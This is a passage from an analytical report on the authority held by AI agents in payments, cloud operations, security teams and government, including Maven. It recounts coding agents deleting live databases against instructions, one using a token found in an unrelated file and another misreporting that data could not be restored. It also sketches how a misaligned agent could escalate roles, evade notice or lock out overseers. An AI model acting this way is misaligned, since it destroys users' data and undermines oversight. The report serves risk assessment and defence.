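The main designs have different functions, and one purchase can use several of them. AP2 records permission to buy and pay. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, passes orders and payment tokens between an agent and a shop. In the first service to use the protocol, the user confirmed each step, and the token was valid only for a specific shop and amount, according to The Mobile Indian's *OpenAI Announces Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, Parental Controls Also Debut*.

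Visa and Mastercard supply tokens that work on their existing card networks. Visa also keeps a directory of agents and merchants it has verified (Visa, 2026). Mastercard's version lets the merchant and the card issuer see that an agent is paying, and can record what the buyer intended, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* (2026).

The x402 protocol lets an AI agent pay a website without a card. The website quotes a price, the agent signs a payment in a stablecoin (a digital token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar), and the website provides the data or service. The payment goes through a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single bank controls.

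| Design | Who can refuse | What caps spending | How to revoke permission | How to reverse a payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Shop, wallet provider, network or payment processor, and the user in direct mode | Limits in the mandate | Let the mandate expire, or have the wallet provider block the credential | Depends on the payment method; the mandates serve as evidence |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | User, shop or payment company | A token for one shop and amount | Cancel the token | Refund or card dispute |
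| Visa and Mastercard | Shop, card issuer or network, and the user if the app asks | The app's limits and the card's own limit | Card issuer or network suspends the token | Refund or card dispute |
| x402 | Seller, and the wallet's owner if the software asks | Wallet balance and any limits in its software | Empty the wallet or cut off the agent's access | Refund, if the seller agrees |

Sellers can also refuse an agent altogether. Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, and United Airlines prohibits outside agents from booking flights, according to Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents*.

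All these controls fail if the agent logs in as the customer, because it then has the customer's permissions. Inc. Russia reports that JPMorgan Chase has banned outside agents from logging in to accounts with customers' credentials.

Customers may struggle to reverse an agent's mistake even when the purchase was made by card. Digiday reports that Target's terms treat an agent's purchases as authorised by the shopper, and Inc. Russia reports that Wells Fargo's new terms make customers responsible for agents they have authorised. A customer could presumably still dispute the charge for a broken television, but might have to keep a working one that the agent bought by mistake.

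### What agents bought in 2026

The clearest figure comes from Link, Stripe's digital wallet. The New York Times' *Who Used A.I. Agents to Shop Over Black Friday?* (2026) reported that agents bought about $20 million of goods during the busiest shopping week of the year. ENTER.CO's *Compras con agentes de IA* (2026) gives the period as Black Friday to Cyber Monday and adds that Stripe processed $40 billion of payments over the same days in 2025. The agents' purchases were equal to about 0.05 percent of that total.

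Link handles only some of the agent purchases that go through Stripe, so the true share is probably higher. But the $20 million also includes any purchases that people approved one by one. Agents could have spent much less on their own authority, and Stripe doesn't appear to have published that amount.

Other counts also suggest a small share:

| What was counted | Agents' part | Share of the total |
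|---|---|---|
| Uber trips and orders, one week in October | About 500 of 320 million | 0.00016% |
| Purchases at retailers studied by Accertify, Black Friday period | Not published | Well under 1% |
| Online purchases worldwide, Bain estimate | Not published | 0.4% of transactions, 0.2% of value |

Inc. Russia reports the Uber figures. The Accertify figure comes from COINTURK's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*, and the Bain estimate comes from iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026). Bain's estimate implies that agents' orders are half the average size. But Forter, a fraud-prevention company, found that agents' orders on its network were more than twice as large as people's own, at $221 compared with $98. Bain and Forter may be counting different things, and Bain's figure looks high compared with Stripe's.

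Growth rates look high because agent spending started from almost nothing. Daily agent spending through Link rose nearly 80-fold between early September and mid-November, and on Black Friday it was 95 percent higher than on the previous Friday. But COINTURK cites Adobe's estimate that all US online retail spending rose from $3.8 billion to $13.1 billion between those two Fridays, an increase of about 245 percent. Agents' share of online retail spending may therefore have fallen on Black Friday, even though their spending set a record. The comparison is rough because Adobe's figure covers retail, while travel made up more than 40 percent of Link's agent spending in one November week.

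COINTURK, citing data from the analytics company Allium, reports that agents made 68.3 million payments on blockchains in the third quarter, worth only $3.7 million in total, or about five cents each. Agents placed orders worth more than five times that total through Link in four days. Some of the blockchain payments may be tests or artificial, because anyone can cheaply send money back and forth between two wallets they own.

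Visa's early transactions were mostly tests. In December 2025, the company reported "hundreds" of agent purchases in controlled pilots, according to Small Business Trends' *Visa Leads Push for AI-Powered Shopping as Secure Transactions Take Off*. Eleven months later, Visa was still testing agent transactions with shops and their payment providers. Mastercard's chief executive told investors on the company's third-quarter call that agent numbers were not yet significant overall.

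Much larger figures usually count sales that AI referred or influenced. Salesforce, which sells AI agents to retailers, credited AI with influencing 23 percent of holiday orders, according to Sostav. But a Salesforce executive said in KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge* that only about 8 percent of shoppers had ever let an agent buy something for them. The analyst Andrew Lipsman says in Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) that most consumers use AI to find products and deals, then click "buy" themselves.

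OpenAI's first attempt to move purchases into ChatGPT was Instant Checkout, launched in 2025, which let people pay without leaving the chat. Walmart shoppers who could buy in the chat completed a purchase about a third as often as those whom ChatGPT sent to Walmart's website, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). OpenAI scaled the feature back in March 2026, as Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) describes. People confirmed every order, so Instant Checkout's results show little about agents' authority to spend.

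### Tools that can make payments

The number of public tool servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, according to Stein. That is nearly a 34-fold increase, but it seems to be part of general growth, since the total number of public agent tools rose about 36-fold over the same period.

Stein had a language model rate each server's payment autonomy from 0 to 4. A server scores 0 if it has no payment function, 1 if it only shows information such as past payments, and 2 if it can create a payment request. It scores 3 if it pays through another company, such as PayPal, and 4 if it pays directly, for instance on a blockchain. Human raters agreed with the model on 83 percent of the ratings.

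The count of 1,578 servers could be too high. Stein's text says they can execute payments, but the chart's caption refers to servers with "any tools for payments", which could include some that only display or request payments. The count could also be too low, because a program that gives an agent control of a whole computer scores 0, even though the agent might use it to buy things with a card saved in the browser. A purchase made that way could also look like the user's own and be missing from the sales figures.

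Some of these servers may be unused or connected to wallets that hold only test money, so their number doesn't show how much agents spend. Stein's scale mostly measures how directly a tool can pay, not whether the agent needs approval, so even a level 4 server may ask a person before each payment.

### How much one fault could cost

Spending caps make it possible to calculate the most that a faulty or misaligned agent could spend. If each agent can spend at most c dollars an hour, N agents share the fault, and it takes h hours to revoke their permission, the total is at most

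c × N × h.

For illustration, suppose the cap is $50 an hour. The last column adds a total limit of $200 for each agent.

| Agents that share the fault | Revoked after 1 hour | Revoked after 6 hours | After 6 hours, with a $200 total limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $300 | $200 |
| 1,000 | $50,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| 100,000 | $5 million | $30 million | $20 million |
| 10 million | $500 million | $3 billion | $2 billion |

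A user can set a spending cap but can't control how many other people's agents have the same fault. A bad update to a popular agent could affect millions of users, whereas a mistake in one person's settings affects only one agent. Muse had more than 10 million active users in November, ENTER.CO reports, though many of them probably hadn't given it a way to pay.

Visa's test suggests that some models reliably handle certain tasks and repeatedly fail others. The models passed 57.2 percent of runs overall. If each attempt had succeeded independently at that rate, a model would have passed all three attempts at a task about 19 percent of the time, but the actual figure was 34.2 percent.

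The bound also assumes that the agent can't raise its own cap, open new wallets or create more agents with caps of their own. A misaligned agent could spend slowly to avoid notice. If 10 million agents each wasted a dollar a week, they would waste $520 million in a year without coming near the hourly cap.

If customers recover a fraction r of the money, they lose at most (1 − r) × c × N × h. But somebody else usually loses the amount they recover. When a customer reverses a payment after the goods have shipped, the shop or a bank may have to absorb the cost.

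### Regulators' concerns

The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) reports that firms worry about fraud in automated payments and are unsure who is liable when an agent pays or what counts as a customer's consent. Stein, whose research was part of a collaboration with the Bank of England, reports that financial regulators are concerned that agents could shift payments towards cryptocurrencies, which have less oversight and fewer ways to reverse a mistake.

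Spending limits and card disputes should keep early losses small for shopping agents with low caps. Even if every Link purchase over the Black Friday weekend had been a mistake and nobody had got a refund, the loss would have been about $20 million. This argument is weaker for stablecoin wallets, and for company agents that pay suppliers' invoices and need far higher limits.

Spending caps might also do little to prevent what Stein calls "agent bank runs", in which many agents withdraw money from banks at the same time. For example, thousands of agents might move their users' savings within minutes of a rumour about a bank. The money would go to accounts in the users' own names, so a limit on purchases wouldn't apply and no customer would have a payment to dispute. Stein describes such risks as mostly theoretical so far. If a run did happen, a short delay on large transfers by agents would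 probably help more than a cap on purchases, because it would give the bank time to respond.

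## What access do AI agents hold in cloud operations and security teams?

A spending cap restrains an AI agent only if the agent can't change it. The people who run the computers where the cap is set can usually change it, and they increasingly share their work with AI agents. Cloud operations teams use agents to keep rented servers and databases running, and security teams use them to look for attackers.

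### Accounts, credentials, roles and administrative rights

Every person or program that uses servers rented from a cloud provider has an account, which identifies them to the provider's software. A credential, such as a password or key, shows that a request comes from that account. Many programs use credentials called tokens, long strings of characters that work for anyone who has a copy. A role is a named set of permissions, for example to read logs and restart the web server. Administrative rights often include permission to change other people's accounts and roles.

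The hospital gives one agent full control of the appointments database and nothing else. A second agent has no database access but can assign roles. The first could seriously damage one service, while the second could gain control of all 200 of the hospital's services by assigning itself a role for each. It could also create a spare account that keeps working after staff suspend the original, or remove the roles of the people who would suspend it.

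A list of an agent's current permissions can therefore badly understate its authority. A better method is to start with that list, add any permissions the agent could obtain by using those already on it, and repeat until there are no more to add. By this method, the first agent can reach one database and the second can reach the whole hospital. An agent that can assign roles without approval is in effect at step 4 of the four-step scale for every action in the account.

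Agents can also gain access through credentials they can read. An agent that can open a file containing an administrator's token can act as the administrator, even if its own role lacks those permissions.

### An alert in a security operations centre

A clerk at a hospital opens an infected invoice on a laptop. The laptop's monitoring software, often based on machine learning, detects an unfamiliar program copying files and raises an alert. The alert joins a long queue in the security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks. An agent looks up who uses the laptop, searches other machines for the same program and reads the email that carried the invoice. It classifies the alert as a real attack and recommends disconnecting the laptop from the network and disabling the clerk's account. An analyst approves, and the agent does both. The hospital's technicians later restore the laptop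 from a clean copy.

If the agent had classified the alert as false, it might have closed it. Closing an alert changes nothing on the network, but perhaps nobody will ever look at that alert again. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, introduced in 2025, can close reports of suspicious emails that it classifies as false alarms. Like software that filters a plant's alarms, it affects which problems people hear about.

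Disabling the clerk's account changes access rights, though in a limited way. An agent that can only remove access can't use that permission to reach new systems, but it could still lock out the entire security team.

Darktrace, which sells AI security software, asked security professionals how much autonomy AI had in their operations centres. Fourteen percent said it could act independently, including some remediation actions, 70 percent said it could act with human approval, and 13 percent said it only made recommendations. Executives were more likely than other staff to report high autonomy (18 percent), so some respondents were probably wrong about their own organisation.

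Security chiefs seem to want more automation than they trust. Strike48's *Agentic Security Survey* (2026), a vendor survey of 100 security chiefs, found that 84 percent agreed agents should do first-level alert work, but only 22 percent were ready to automate it fully. Khaleej Times' *As AI agent use grows in the UAE* (2026) reports that HelpAG, a security company in the United Arab Emirates, has put more than 20 agents into its operations centre and uses other agents to supervise them. A person remains ultimately accountable at HelpAG but doesn't necessarily approve each action.

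### A fault in cloud operations

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells DevOps Agent, which investigates why a service has failed. The permissions AWS was adding in July 2026 were still read-only, according to Classmethod's *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026* (2026). On 25 August, AWS's *What's new* (2026) announced "directed actions", operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform. Those that create or modify anything are disabled by default.

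In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, Takayama (2026) tested the feature that week on a demonstration network with a broken connection. The agent investigated the fault and wrote a plan to add a network route. When told to carry out the plan, it asked for approval. Takayama clicked a button to approve it, the agent added the route, and the application recovered.

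Several separate limits apply to each change. The agent can carry out only the actions in

(R ∩ L ∩ A) − D,

where R is what the customer's role for the agent permits, L is the list of actions AWS supports, A is what the operator has just approved, and D is what the agent must refuse regardless. In another of Takayama's tests, the repair was to restore a firewall rule for a database. R included that action but L did not, so the agent couldn't perform it. D includes deleting servers, databases and storage, which operators have to do themselves.

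AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), the standard set of permissions for changes made by its DevOps agent, is very broad. It allows everything except nine groups of actions, which mostly concern accounts, identities and access, and it still permits a few read-only actions in those groups. The exclusions keep the agent from assigning itself new roles.

The standard policy still leaves some routes to wider access. It doesn't exclude AWS's storage service, which includes the access rules on storage folders, or its secrets service, which includes stored passwords. By itself, the policy would therefore let the agent open a folder to outsiders or read a password. The list of supported actions may well block both, but a customer who doesn't want to rely on that list can write a narrower policy.

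Microsoft's equivalent, Azure SRE Agent, has more complicated defaults. *Run modes* describes a Review mode, in which the agent asks before changing infrastructure, and an Autonomous mode, in which it acts at once and reports afterwards. The general default is Review, but each incident response plan and scheduled task defaults to Autonomous. The general setting applies only where a plan or task has no setting of its own.

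A new agent starts with read-only access, according to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*. Microsoft explains elsewhere that the agent must request an administrator's authorisation to make a change, and that it returns to its own identity when the task is done. But once a company gives the agent permission to change its live servers, a response plan left on its default setting will run without anyone's approval. This default contradicts Microsoft's own advice to use Review mode for production incidents.

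| | AWS DevOps Agent | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Yes, by default | Yes, by default |
| Recommend a repair | Yes | Yes |
| Change a service | Off by default, and each change needs approval once it is on | Not with its default access; with write access, it depends on the mode |
| Delete a service or its data | Refused, even with approval | Blocked |
| Assign roles | Excluded from the standard policy | Not with its default access |

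Even in Review mode, the approve and deny buttons apply only to actions on Azure infrastructure. The agent can send an email or post a message without approval unless the owner adds other controls.

### The Five Eyes guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) advises organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. CISA (2026) announced this joint guidance on 1 May 2026 with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

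The introduction also says that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities". If so, some organisations were already acting against the advice when it was published. The agencies don't estimate how many, and the guidance is voluntary.

Each AI agent should have its own identity, only the permissions its task requires, and credentials that expire when the task is complete. No agent should be able to change its own privileges or write to the logs that record its actions. A person should approve high-impact actions such as system resets, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions count as high-impact.

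One of the scenarios shows how a person can use an agent's permissions to do what their own don't allow. A company lets an agent install software updates and gives it permission to write to files across the whole system. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. Security engineers call this a confused deputy. Security agents are particularly exposed to a related attack because they constantly read emails and files that attackers may have written and that could contain instructions to the agent.

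The agencies suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person only when the stakes are high. This advice is weaker than it looks because, as with AI code review, agents built on the same model may all miss the same mistake. The agencies give better advice when they tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency, since being able to reverse an action helps whatever caused the mistake.

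### What organisations report

Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports on an October 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. While 84 percent said they could see how AI accesses their data and systems, only 49 percent said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

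If 70 percent of the organisations have dropped some approvals and 51 percent don't claim a complete audit trail, at least 21 percent are in both groups (70 + 51 − 100).

The article doesn't name who paid for the survey. The only person it quotes is an executive at Illumio, which sells software that restricts connections between systems, so Illumio is a likely sponsor and benefits from alarming answers. The article also doesn't explain how the organisers chose the respondents, who may not be typical. The 70 percent is a share of organisations, so a company that lets an agent send password-reset emails without approval could count the same as one that lets an agent rebuild its servers.

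The survey also asked respondents to name their two main controls for AI. Only a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, making it the least common answer. Guardrails, meaning instructions and constraints built into the AI itself, were near the top. This ranking is worrying because a list of permitted actions enforced outside the agent still limits it when it ignores its instructions.

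Another survey gives the audit figure some support. In March, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reported that 68 percent of organisations couldn't clearly tell agents' activity from people's. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* says that Aembit, which sells access controls for software and agents, commissioned the survey. The two surveys used different questions and share a commercial slant, so their agreement is only modest evidence.

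### Dormant agents

Many agents keep their access after people stop using them. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reports that Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. About 76 percent of those switched on had not run in 60 days, and 44 percent had not run in 180 days. The 180-day figure is the better measure of neglect, since an agent that prepares a quarterly report could easily be idle for 60 days.

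About a quarter of the dormant agents accepted requests from the internet without checking who had sent them, so an outsider could start them. If "dormant" means idle for 60 days, that is about 19 percent of all the agents examined. Also, 19 percent of agents had keys in their settings that never expired. An attacker, or another agent that finds its address, can still use a forgotten agent of this kind.

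Arrakis, which produced the study, sells security for agents. Its customers may have unusually many agents or unusually messy ones, and a few large customers could account for much of the total. The study also counts agents regardless of what they can do. The basic finding is still plausible, because nothing breaks when people forget to remove an agent's access.

### Two deleted databases

Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental businesses. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, says it took nine seconds.

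The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a credential. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send the deletion command to Railway, the company's cloud provider. Nobody had given it the token for this task, but it could read the file.

When asked afterwards why it did this, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This is weak evidence of what caused the action, since a model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything. It is clearer that the agent's instructions, which Crane says prohibited running destructive commands without a request, did not prevent the deletion.

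The damage depended much more on the surroundings than on the agent:

- *Permission.* Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it could delete anything in the account. He says Railway offered no narrower kind. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account, says narrower ones existed but concedes that the choice wasn't obvious.
- *Backup.* The deletion also removed the ordinary backups, which Crane says Railway kept in the same volume. He had to restore a copy that was three months old. Railway had separate disaster backups at another site, but its software made the backups look unavailable.
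- *Recovery time.* More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. By 27 April it had done so, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). In the meantime, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent a day helping to reconstruct these from payment records, calendars and emails.

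Railway already gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it, but commands sent directly by software had no such delay. If they had, Crane could have reversed the agent's mistake in minutes. Railway has since extended the delay to those commands. AWS's and Microsoft's bans on deletion would not have helped in a case like this, because they apply only to the companies' own operations agents, and a coding agent with a token doesn't go through those agents.

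In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin had a milder accident while trying out Replit's coding agent. By his account, it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no further changes without permission. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. The agent had access to the live database as part of its job, and a usable backup kept the loss small. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones.

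### The cost of waiting for a person

Taking access away from agents would prevent some accidents, but it would also slow down defenders. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes an attacker whose agents produced nearly 80 software modules and more than 70 techniques for evading detection, cutting weeks of work to days. The attacker later used the results to deploy ransomware. An executive at the security company Proofpoint told Khaleej Times that attackers can find and exploit a weakness within 90 seconds. Both companies sell defences, and the newspaper doesn't say how Proofpoint measured this. But even if an attack takes an hour, an alert that no one reads until morning is of little use.

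Sophos also points out that attackers still have to get in, move between machines and send stolen data out through channels that defenders can watch. Defenders therefore have several chances to interrupt an attack, and some interruptions take little effort and are easy to reverse.

Whether to act before a person has looked depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, D the damage that acting at once would prevent, and C the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting at once is better on average if

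p > C / (C + D).

Suppose waiting for an analyst during a real attack costs the hospital another $50,000. Cutting off a clerk's laptop by mistake costs $200 in lost work, so the hospital should cut it off automatically if the alert has at least a 0.4 percent chance of being real. Cutting off the drug-ordering server by mistake might cost $500,000, which raises the threshold to about 91 percent. A security team could reasonably let software isolate laptops at step 4 but require step 2 for the server.

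This is a strong argument for fast containment but a weaker one for giving a language model wide access. Isolating a laptop requires only one narrow permission, and hand-written rules and older machine-learning systems did it before agents existed. The team can also cap how many machines software can isolate in an hour. Without a cap, a faulty or manipulated agent could shut down the hospital's network while appearing to defend it.

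Investigating alerts is harder without agents. If agents handle 2,000 alerts a day and a person needs ten minutes for each, replacing them would take about 333 hours a day, or 42 analysts on eight-hour shifts. Few hospitals could find that many analysts during an emergency. If the agents came under suspicion, the team would probably have to ignore most alerts. Its best fallback would be to keep the simple isolation rules running on a system that the agents can't change.

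## How far do governments and armed forces rely on AI systems?

A hospital can usually reconnect a laptop that its software cut off by mistake. Governments' mistakes can be harder to undo, because officials decide who gets benefits, whom to investigate and, in a war, what to bomb. AI now has a part in four rather different kinds of government work:

- *Staff assistance.* A language model drafts a letter or summarises a report, and an official corrects it.
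- *Eligibility and enforcement.* Software helps decide whether somebody gets a payment, a job or a visit from the police.
- *Intelligence analysis.* AI sorts or interprets information about other countries and possible threats.
- *Military command.* AI finds possible targets and suggests how to attack them.

Counts of AI projects or users don't measure how much authority a government has given AI. A government with ten projects could give AI more authority than one with 500 if one of the ten decided everyone's pension and the 500 only drafted letters.

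### The US federal inventory

The White House Office of Management and Budget collects a yearly list of AI uses from federal agencies. The 2025 list, released in April 2026, has 3,611 entries. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase over 2024 at 69 percent, but GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts it at 105 percent.

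GovExec and Brookings start from different 2024 totals for federal AI use cases. GovExec uses 1,757, which is probably an early count. CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) gives 2,133, which fits Brookings' percentage.

Some of the growth comes only from better reporting. NASA reported 425 AI uses, up from 18, mainly because it began listing research projects, a spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the government's total rose by about 51 percent.

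Most of the listed systems are not in regular use. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tabulation of OMB's file, counts 1,040 deployed uses, 440 pilots, 1,479 in development or procurement and 314 that agencies have retired. Another 338 have no stage listed. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives a figure of 1,818 "deployed or piloted" uses, which seems to include those 338. FedScoop reports that agencies had more uses in operation than in 2024.

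The agencies with the longest lists are often not the ones whose AI most affects people:

| Agency | Uses in 2025 | High-impact uses | High-impact share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |

Even the high-impact label covers very different systems. GovExec's examples from Veterans Affairs include a tool that summarises clinical data and a network-security tool with "automated enforcement".

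### Changes in the rules

In 2024, US federal agencies had to flag AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting people's rights or safety. In 2025, the Trump administration replaced this standard with a "high-impact" label for AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. Brookings reports that flagged uses rose from 351 to 445, but fell from 16.5 to 12.3 percent of all listed uses.

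The narrower definition may explain much of the fall in the share. Agencies put another 110 uses in a new category for systems that OMB's rules presume to be high-impact but that the agencies decided were not. Adding them would raise the share to 15.4 percent.

Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found 32 that were no longer flagged, including machine-learning tools that sort threats for FBI field offices. In more than half of these cases, the agency justified the change by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. But even when the AI is not the formal basis for a decision, an FBI agent who reads the top-ranked threats first may never reach the one at the bottom.

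OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and national security systems in other departments. It also lets agencies report each of 20 common kinds of AI use only once, however many offices use it, unless the use is high-impact. Most of the 20 are minor, such as booking travel, but two of them, writing code and managing security controls, could give an AI system far more access than most of the projects that agencies list separately.

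An entry also doesn't show how many people use a system. According to FedScoop, an OMB official told a conference that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least 10,000 employees access to a major chatbot.

For deployed high-impact uses, agencies must also describe their safeguards. AI Analytics found that for each safeguard, agencies gave no answer for about 71 percent of the 445 high-impact uses. They reported an established fail-safe for 37 and an established appeal process for 16. Some of the blanks are presumably for systems not yet in use, but Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information. An agency that leaves a field blank may still have the safeguard, but nobody outside the agency can rely on it.

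The missing information about fail-safes would help show how much agencies depend on AI. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires agencies to have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that performs badly, but such a plan is of little use if the agency has no other way to do the work.

### Surveys and targets in other countries

The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* covers 36 member countries; the United States and Germany didn't take part. Of the 36 governments, 31 used AI for internal processes and 27 used it in public services, but only 13 used it in policymaking and 12 in oversight. The most common use of generative AI was to help staff with tasks such as drafting and searching. Eleven countries audited systems after deployment.

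The survey was published later but covers 2023 and 2024, before most agent products existed. A country with only one chatbot could presumably also count as using AI in public services.

Brazil's Alice, one of the OECD's examples, checks government purchases for signs of fraud or error. In 2023, it analysed nearly 191,000 purchases and triggered 203 audits. Alice can't punish anyone, but it has more influence than its formal authority suggests because it helps determine which 0.1 percent of purchases auditors examine closely.

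ITIF's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index* (2026), which Google sponsored, is based on a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, including the United States and Germany. It scores enthusiasm, empowerment, access to tools, training and how far AI is part of everyday work. Because it doesn't measure how many decisions are automated, a country could score well on all five without letting AI decide anything, or score badly while an old program automatically refuses benefit claims.

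The United Arab Emirates has announced a plan to use AI agents in half of its public sector. This is a target, so it doesn't show what agents do now. "Half" could mean half of the agencies, services or individual decisions. The government could claim success if half of its ministries had an agent that answered questions about opening hours, even if no agent had any real authority.

South Korea's science ministry also plans to use agents in administration. Its new development team already uses one that searches for news about AI and gives government agencies an analysis each morning, according to Global Government Forum. This use is at step 1 of the four-step scale.

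### Michigan's false fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a program that looked for fraud in benefit claims. MiDAS used hand-written rules, not machine learning, but it is an older example of software making official decisions at step 4.

One rule spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight. The program would assign her $500 of earnings for each week, so she would seem to have hidden $4,000 of income during the weeks she claimed benefits.

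The program then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked, and could treat a missing reply as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount, and the state could take money from wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings, and IEEE Spectrum described the results in 2018. MiDAS had made 40,195 findings without any human involvement, and 85 percent of them were wrong. Staff had some part in another 22,589, of which 44 percent were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings were false, including about 10,000 that involved staff. Human involvement may have prevented many errors, although the two groups of cases could have differed in other ways.

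Michigan stopped making findings without human review in August 2015, after 22 months. But the review of past cases took until 2017, and the state did not agree to a $20 million settlement with claimants until 2022, nine years after the program started.

A learning system could be far more accurate than MiDAS and still accuse mostly innocent people, because fraud is fairly rare. If b is the fraction of claims that are fraudulent, s is the fraction of fraudulent claims the system flags, and f is the fraction of honest claims it flags by mistake, then the fraction of flagged claims that are really fraudulent is

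b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f).

If 2 percent of claims are fraudulent (b), and the system flags 90 percent of fraudulent claims (s) and 5 percent of legitimate ones (f), only about 27 percent of the flagged claims are fraudulent. An official who approves every flag would be wrong about nearly three in four flagged claims, even though the system classifies about 95 percent of all claims correctly.

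### When an official's approval counts

The US government has recently acknowledged that an official's signature doesn't prove a person made the decision. In Kupor (2026), *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, the director of the federal personnel office advises agencies on which uses of AI in hiring are high-impact. Under its "functional, not formal" test, an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision if officials approve it without checking the underlying record themselves.

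This is a sensible test, but it conflicts with the memo's other purpose of getting agencies to hire faster with AI. If 300 people apply for a job and a full review of each application takes ten minutes, reviewing them all takes 50 hours. If an official spends one minute on each AI summary instead, the work takes five hours. Much of that saving comes from skipping the independent review that would keep the system out of the high-impact category.

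AI can legitimately save some time, for instance by pointing to the page where an applicant lists a qualification. But an agency that reports both a 90 percent time saving and a full human review of every application should have to explain how it did both.

### Intelligence analysis

Little public evidence shows how far intelligence agencies rely on AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites reports that the CIA uses AI to help analyse other countries' plans and capabilities, and that its deputy director said the agency had recently produced its first "autonomous" intelligence report. "Autonomous" could mean that a model wrote the report and sent it to readers, or that it wrote a draft which analysts then checked.

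Intelligence reports can lead to military action even though they have no authority to order it. For example, a president may send troops if a model wrongly concludes that an army is preparing to attack. Readers often can't check the conclusion because they can't see the secret sources, so a misaligned model that wrote such reports could have a lot of influence at step 1.

### From detection to strike with Maven

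The best-documented military system is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir developed for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in surveillance footage. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, demonstrated the current version in March 2026, as described in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). An attack on a target might go through these steps:

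1. Maven combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps on one screen.
2. Software picks out a possible target, and an operator confirms it as a detection with a few clicks.
3. Maven proposes courses of action, including which available weapon to use.
4. An official selects one.
5. The official uses Maven to start the attack.

According to this description, Maven advises on what to attack and how (step 1), and a person must approve a strike (step 2). The Pentagon declined to answer DefenseScoop's questions about how commands use Maven. A former senior defence official said that AI was not running the war in the Middle East, though the demonstration could easily give that impression.

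Bloomberg (2026) reported in March that Maven had also integrated Anthropic's language model, Claude, although the Trump administration had ordered federal agencies in late February to stop using the company's products. A general-purpose model like Claude is a more plausible source of misaligned behaviour than Maven's narrow image-recognition software.

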